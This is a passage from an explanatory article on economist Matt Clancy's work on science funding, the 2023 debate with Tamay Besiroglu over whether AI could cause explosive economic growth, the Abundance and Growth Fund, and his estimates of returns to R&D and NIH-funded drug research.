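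The model counts only health and income, so it gives knowledge no value for its own sake. It covers biological dangers but not those from AI itself, which Clancy excluded because companies were driving progress in AI, largely outside academic science.

### Safe acceleration

Clancy concluded that funders should treat speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate goals. He compared this to climate policy, where a government can support economic growth and subsidise clean energy at the same time. He had hoped that better science would by itself make the time of perils less deadly, but the effect looked too small. A programme that brought science forward by a year would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 per cent to make up for the danger arriving sooner, while a year of science normally cuts ordinary mortality by about 0.26 per cent.

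He told 80,000 Hours that the programme's mantra had become "safe acceleration": "you check the crosswalk for pedestrians and then you hit the gas". While writing the report, he treated every grant as possibly harmful until someone persuaded him otherwise, and he favoured social science, which few people expect anyone to misuse. Afterwards he assumed faster science was probably good and consulted the biosecurity team about dangers he might miss. He also started a separate line of grants to reduce technological risk, though by 2024 it had not done much.

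Some colleagues still doubted that faster science was good on balance, but according to Clancy, most of them accepted it when combined with work on its risks.

Besides paying for living literature reviews, the programme supported the Institute for Replication, which rechecks the data and analysis of articles in leading economics journals. The institute checks papers routinely, so that authors need not take a check as a personal attack. Clancy also wanted science funders to test new ways of choosing projects, with economists measuring the results. Coefficient Giving later said his grants had played a major role in its decision to launch the fund he now directs.

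### The Asterisk debate

Clancy's distrust of models that go far beyond experience also shaped his views on AI. In June 2023 *Asterisk* magazine published *The Great Inflection*, his debate with Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and associate director of Epoch, which studies trends in AI. They discussed whether AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do, far beyond the systems of the time, would cause "explosive growth", meaning growth at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century for at least a decade. For the United States that is about 20 per cent a year, or some 90 years of ordinary growth in ten. Besiroglu thought this 65 per cent likely and Clancy 10 to 20 per cent, though Clancy did expect AI to raise growth.

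Besiroglu started from a standard theory in which growth depends on new ideas. Doubling the number of workers and machines more than doubles output, because the extra workers also produce ideas, which any number of people can use at once. Human populations grow slowly, but digital workers could multiply as fast as companies can build chips.

Clancy answered with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which a new technology requires many different tasks and none can be skipped. In an example with 100 workers and 100 tasks, innovation gets harder, so each task needs 1 per cent more work every year. If machines take over one task, the 100 workers can share the other 99, which gives each task about 1 per cent more labour. The two changes cancel out and growth stays at 2 per cent.

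If machines take over 50 tasks at once and the displaced workers stay idle, nothing speeds up, because the other 50 tasks take as long as before. The tasks that people must still do are bottlenecks, because they limit the speed of the whole process. If the displaced workers retrain, each remaining task has two workers and takes half the time, so technology advances twice as fast. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over every task.

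Growth stays steady only if machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks that people *still do* each year. If they instead take over one of the original 100 tasks every year, each newly automated task frees 2 per cent of the workers when 50 tasks are left, and 10 per cent when ten are left. Growth would then speed up well before the last task was automated, even though the number of tasks automated each year stayed the same. The model therefore leaves the debate open, because the outcome depends on how quickly the remaining human tasks would disappear.

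Clancy relied on history for this point. Machines had already replaced many dockworkers, assembly workers and people who did calculations by hand, and companies had always had an incentive to automate the expensive work that remained. Yet US growth had stayed near 2 per cent a year for more than a century.

Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each did a narrow job and often required costly changes elsewhere, whereas an AI that could do anything a person can do might take over many tasks at once. Earlier automation also depended on scarce engineers, while computing power grows with investment. He expected computing power to go from enough to automate the first 20 per cent of tasks to enough for 90 per cent within a few decades. Even if a quarter of tasks could not be automated, he thought output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold.

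Clancy pointed out that the computing power used for AI had increased hugely over the previous decade without yet raising growth. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops need time to grow and drug trials need time to show results. Many jobs have no written data for a machine to learn from, and many professions require a licence. Lawyers on both sides of a patent dispute could use AI and cancel out each other's efforts. Besiroglu thought that a richer economy could run many experiments at once and replace others with simulations, and that the possible gains would put great pressure on governments to change their rules. Clancy called much of this speculative, and added that the products of industries with no bottlenecks would become so cheap that those industries would hardly count in GDP.

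The history Clancy describes shows that machines can take over a great deal of work without speeding up growth. It is weaker evidence about a machine that can do almost any job, which was the premise of the debate from the start. But Besiroglu's point about computing power is mostly about how soon people could build such a machine, and less about how quickly hospitals, courts and builders would use it.

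### Fifty years of blueprints

In the 2024 interview, Clancy gave the same estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and said that even 5 per cent growth a year would be remarkable. He also made a new argument, in which he imagined 100 billion digital scientists handing over the designs for the next 50 years of technology. Many countries are already in a similar position, since they are about 50 years behind the United States and could copy its technology. The most successful of them, in East Asia, grew by about 10 per cent a year, and perhaps 15 per cent in a single year, but did not sustain 20 per cent.

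This is better evidence than the history of automation, because it separates having an idea from using it. However, the countries that caught up gained technology but not a new workforce, whereas advanced AI would supply both. Clancy accepted that growth of 10 per cent had precedents, but it would still be five times the US average.

Rodriguez suggested that AI would concentrate on removing whatever was slowing growth. Clancy replied that his programme dealt with important problems that people had long had good reason to solve, and many were still unsolved. He added that if full automation took a long time, people might by then be rich enough to care more about things that machines could not provide. Taylor Swift's fans, for example, can stream all her songs but still pay a lot to see her in person.

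Besiroglu had cited the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for a sudden jump in growth. Clancy had since checked estimates for the years from about 1200 to 1600 and found growth at industrial rates in roughly a third of them, though later declines wiped out the gains. The Industrial Revolution sustained growth rates that had already occurred in some earlier years, but modern economies do not have occasional years of 20 per cent growth that AI could sustain. He therefore thought explosive growth would be a bigger break with the past than its supporters claimed.

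Clancy said he would take explosive growth more seriously if many industries rapidly adopted AI, or if teams of scientists shrank because researchers were using machines for work their co-authors had done. He also said he was glad that writing *New Things Under the Sun* was no longer his full-time job, since AI might soon be able to do it.

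## The Abundance and Growth Fund and work since 2025

Open Philanthropy launched the Abundance and Growth Fund on 11 March 2025. The fund had at least $120 million to spend over three years on speeding up economic growth and scientific and technological progress, and on lowering the cost of living. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, committed $60 million, and other private donors matched it. Patrick Collison, who had helped start progress studies, also contributed.

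The fund took over two existing lines of grants from Open Philanthropy, which had given over $20 million to innovation policy since 2021 and almost $27 million to housing reform since 2015. Most of the housing money went to the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for cities to allow more homes. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) cites New York's "City of Yes" zoning reform as a success for this work. The city's planners expect the reform to add 80,000 homes over 15 years, though New York needs hundreds of thousands.

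Clancy was the fund's interim lead until 30 May 2025, when Open Philanthropy made him its permanent lead after a competitive search. In Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025), he said his earlier programme had tried to help people discover and invent more, but new ideas are of little use until someone turns them into housing, medicine or energy. The fund therefore planned to work on energy infrastructure, cheaper and shorter clinical trials, and "state capacity", a government's ability to hire good staff and act quickly.

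Clancy set out the reasoning in January 2026 in the Abundance and Growth Fund's *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth*. He calls a permitting process or a drug approval procedure a "social technology" because it turns time and labour into results, and he thinks research and trials can improve it as they can improve a machine. This can be difficult because the people involved may not agree that anything should change. For example, a city's residents may oppose new housing that would help people who want to move there, and Clancy thinks rising incomes tend to strengthen the residents' side.

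### Grants, staff and a new name

The early grants were small compared with the budget. Open Philanthropy's *YIMBY Melbourne* (2025) records a grant of $500,000 over two years to a group that campaigns against limits on housing in Australia. Open Philanthropy also gave $500,000 to the Center for Building in North America for building code reform and $900,000 to the Center for Scientific Integrity for its Medical Evidence Project. Klemin (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* that the state government in Melbourne later adopted the standards for three-storey townhouses that YIMBY Melbourne had recommended. This policy change doesn't show how much the grant contributed.

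Clancy's job changed from running one programme to managing specialists. The team more than doubled in November 2025, according to Klemin (2025). Jordan Dworkin now leads innovation policy, Clancy's old field. Coefficient Giving lists Alex Armlovich as working on housing, Willow Latham-Proença on energy, and Dylan Matthews on state capacity and new areas. It also lists Saloni Dattani as advising on clinical trials and Nisha Austin as running operations.

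Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving the same month, choosing a name that reflected its work as a funder and adviser for many donors. The Abundance and Growth Fund, with half its money from outside, was already an example of that work. Clancy's title is now program director. In July 2026 Caleb Watney became Coefficient Giving's first managing director of public policy, in charge of the fund, US AI policy and government relations, according to its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, Clancy's former employer, with early support from Open Philanthropy. Watney and Clancy know this grantee very well, but that may make it harder for them to judge it as outsiders would.

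### What a dollar of research returns

Clancy, in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, estimates that a dollar of R&D produces about $5.50 of GDP. This is an average for all American R&D, and companies pay for about four times as much of it as the federal government does. He adapted the method from Jones and Summers. Suppose a country spends a share *s* of one year's income on new technology, and income per person is higher by a proportion *g* in every later year. At an interest rate *r*, that permanent gain is worth *g*/*r* today, so the benefit per dollar is

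*g* / (*s* × *r*) = 1.8% / (6.5% × 5%) ≈ 5.5

The 6.5 per cent consists of 2.5 per cent of GDP for R&D and 4 per cent for net private investment, representing the cost of building new ideas into machines and products. Without the investment, the same formula gives $14.40, the figure that the fund's launch announcement credits to Jones and Summers. Including it makes Clancy's version more cautious, but the result is still sensitive to the interest rate. A rate of 3 per cent would raise the return to about $9.

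Clancy doubles the figure to $11 to include benefits outside GDP, mainly better health. He also finds that the average return has fallen from nearly $8 in 1998 to about $4.25, because growth has slowed.

For a government deciding whether to raise or cut its budget, the return on the next dollar matters more than the average. Clancy puts it at $2 to $5 for public research, using three kinds of evidence:

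- An extra dollar for the NIH leads to about $2 to $3 in sales of new drugs.
- In a programme for small firms, a €1.6 million grant was worth about €2 million to the firm that won it, and other research suggests that benefits to other firms multiply such gains by two to four. Together these imply $2.50 to $5 per dollar.
- The NIH projects that the 2009 stimulus rescued did between 7 and 43 per cent worse than normal ones. Applied to the average of $5.50, that gives $3.14 to $5.12.

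The three ranges measure different things, so they agree less than they seem to. The first counts drug sales, and the last assumes that the average for all R&D also holds for the NIH. Studies of the whole economy address the question more directly and find larger effects. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, used Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate to warn against cutting research to reduce the deficit. But that estimate is a yearly rate, so comparing it directly with a total per dollar requires knowing how long the benefits last.

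Clancy thinks public research may pay for itself through higher taxes. Federal taxes take about 17 per cent of GDP, so a return of $2 to $5.12 on each dollar spent would bring in only 34 to 87 cents in tax. However, an estimate by Dyèvre implies that an extra $2 billion of public R&D raises productivity by 0.025 per cent after five years. When Clancy entered this gain in a Congressional Budget Office tool, the projected deficit fell by $7 billion over ten years. In 2026 his fund and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation joined other funders in offering money for new research on the returns to public R&D.

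Clancy wants the government to spend more on research, but he would be disappointed if the research system stayed the same. In one example, he assumes that a dollar spent on research about research produces $5.50 worth of extra research. If each of those dollars produced $5.50 of growth, the total would be $30.25.

### If the NIH had been 40 per cent smaller

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by about 40 per cent. Clancy worked with Pierre Azoulay and Danielle Li of MIT and Bhaven Sampat of Johns Hopkins University to find out which drugs depended on research that would have been eliminated if a similar cut had been made earlier. *Science* published their paper that year.

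They used peer review scores to identify the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007, which they called "at risk". The other data, described in Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025), were 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 and their patents. They looked for patents that acknowledged an NIH grant and for patents that cited an NIH-funded paper. The counts below come from Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH*.

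| Link between drug and research | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges NIH funding | 40 | 7% |
| A patent acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |
| The drug is "highly linked" to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |
| A patent cites research from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |

The linked drugs include Gleevec, which treats leukaemia, and Truvada, which treats and prevents HIV, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH*. The authors found no evidence that drugs linked to at-risk grants were less valuable than others.

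The 14 drugs are the most direct evidence. They make up 35 per cent of the 40 drugs with acknowledged NIH support, so the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of grants contributed nearly their proportional share. Although 14 is a small number, this fits Clancy's earlier conclusion that review scores only weakly predict success.

The 51 per cent is harder to interpret, because a drug counts if its patents cite even one paper from an at-risk grant. If a drug's patents cited five NIH-funded papers, and each had a 40 per cent chance of coming from an at-risk grant, the chance of at least one link would be about 92 per cent (1 − 0.6⁵). Galasso had raised a similar problem with Clancy's work on farm patents, where nobody knew how many outside citations to expect by chance. In MIT's *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, a co-author says only that more than half of the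 drugs "are connected to" such research. The Times Higher Education headline used the word "affected", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

A link doesn't show that a drug would have arrived later or not at all with a smaller NIH. Another laboratory might have made the same discovery, a company or charity might have funded the work, or the NIH might have made every grant smaller instead of cancelling the weakest ones. The study also starts from successful drugs, so it can't show how many at-risk grants led to nothing, or what the money saved would have achieved elsewhere. But it also leaves out scientists trained through the grants, medical advances other than drugs, and discoveries that reached a patent through several intermediate papers. The true loss could be larger or smaller than the counts suggest. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy said he liked the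 project partly because non-specialists could easily understand the method.

### A trillion dollars from a tenth of a point

In April 2026, Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, estimated the value of raising US growth per person from 2 to 2.1 per cent for a single year. Growth then returns to 2 per cent, but incomes stay 0.1 per cent higher than they would have been. GDP per person is about $90,000, so the gain is $90 a year. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years:

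$90 × 340 million people × 25 years = $765 billion

Growth of 2.1 per cent is 5 per cent faster than usual, and Clancy assumes that health improves 5 per cent faster too. US life expectancy normally rises by about 0.1 years per year, so each person gains an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. He values a year of life at $282,000, the bottom of the US health department's range:

0.005 × $282,000 × 340 million people ≈ $479 billion

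The total is about $1.2 trillion. At $1.5 million per year of life, the top of the same range, the health gain alone would be worth about $2.6 trillion.

Clancy acknowledges that this calculation ignores discounting, future growth and people not yet born. Discounting at 5 per cent greatly reduces the total, to roughly $500 billion. The 25 years of extra income are then worth about $430 billion today. The extra days of life are worth about $70 billion, because they come around 40 years from now for the average person.

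Including future people brings the figure back up. The income gain starts at $30.6 billion a year and grows with the economy at 2 per cent. If the gain lasts forever, it is worth $30.6 billion divided by the interest rate minus the growth rate. This is about $1 trillion at an interest rate of 5 per cent, $3.1 trillion at 3 per cent and $0.6 trillion at 7 per cent.

Clancy also built a fuller model, with a web tool that he wrote with the help of Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), the model covers 300 years and calculates how much cash, paid today, would leave people equally well off without the faster growth. With its default settings, it also gives $1.2 trillion. The agreement is partly luck, because the simple version makes large errors in opposite directions.

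The estimate also assumes that technology accounts for all growth in income. In his 2023 paper on the risks of science, Clancy assumed it accounted for only half. On that assumption, a 5 per cent boost to technological progress would add 0.05 percentage points to growth, and the income gain in the simple version would fall to about $380 billion.

The $90 is an average, but Clancy specifies that he means "broadly shared" progress, and past growth was not shared very evenly. In a 2025 essay for *Works in Progress* magazine, he noted that US GDP per person had almost doubled during his lifetime while median household income had risen by only about 35 per cent. If the extra growth followed the same pattern, a typical household's income would rise by about 0.04 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The total in dollars would be the same, but it would do less good because, as Clancy points out, an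 extra $1,000 matters more to someone who earns $30,000 than to someone who earns $300,000. On the other hand, the estimate counts only Americans, which understates the benefit because new technologies eventually spread to other countries.

These corrections could change the estimate by a factor of several, but even a few hundred billion dollars is a lot for one year of slightly faster growth. Finding a policy that would cause that growth is harder than estimating its value. If one such increase is worth $1.2 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it would justify the whole $120 million fund. A value that large makes almost any grant look worthwhile, so it is little help in choosing between grants.

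### AI and the future of the field

Clancy's statements about AI since 2025 mostly concern how it might change research and policy. In the *Works in Progress* essay, he wrote that AI and robotics might replace much human labour and make meaningful work harder to find. In his answers on R&D funding, he expected AI to reverse the decline in the return on research, but he couldn't say how large the gain would be, because bottlenecks like those he had described to Besiroglu might limit it. In January 2026 he added that if invention does speed up, removing the approvals and permits that delay the use of new technology becomes more valuable, so his doubts about explosive growth became an argument for the fund's work.

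In July 2026, Clancy (2026) argued in *Five Reasons to Study the Economics of Innovation* that modern AI gives economists of innovation a powerful new tool, because it handles text well and science produces a great deal of text in papers, patents and computer code. But AI may also change science so much that these economists need "entirely new theories and empirics". Findings from before AI could then become like economic history, with doubtful relevance to policy. That would apply to much of his own work, including the $5.50 estimate, which uses averages since the 1950s, and the NIH study, which covers grants up to 2007.

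The essay introduced recorded lectures from a free online course for economics PhD students, which the Institute for Progress had just run for the third time. The course has 11 lectures of about an hour each. Clancy teaches the one on science and the returns to R&D, Azoulay covers open science, and Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto covers AI and innovation. Clancy argued that governments need more people with this training, because they employ many scientists and economists but few economists who work on science policy.

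Clancy does not give a new probability of explosive growth in any of these pieces to replace his earlier 10 to 20 per cent. AI has become much better at research since he debated Besiroglu in 2023, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result. This supports Besiroglu's view that machines could take over many research tasks quickly, but it doesn't contradict Clancy's argument, because these fields need few physical experiments and no regulator's approval. In a 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving suggests that medicine may develop unevenly, with AI speeding up literature reviews and the design of molecules much more than laboratory work, clinical trials or regulation. In the same call, it treats explosive growth as a possibility worth planning for. Clancy's 2026 figures for US growth are still 1 to 2 per cent a year, but they are long-run averages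 and would not show a recent acceleration.
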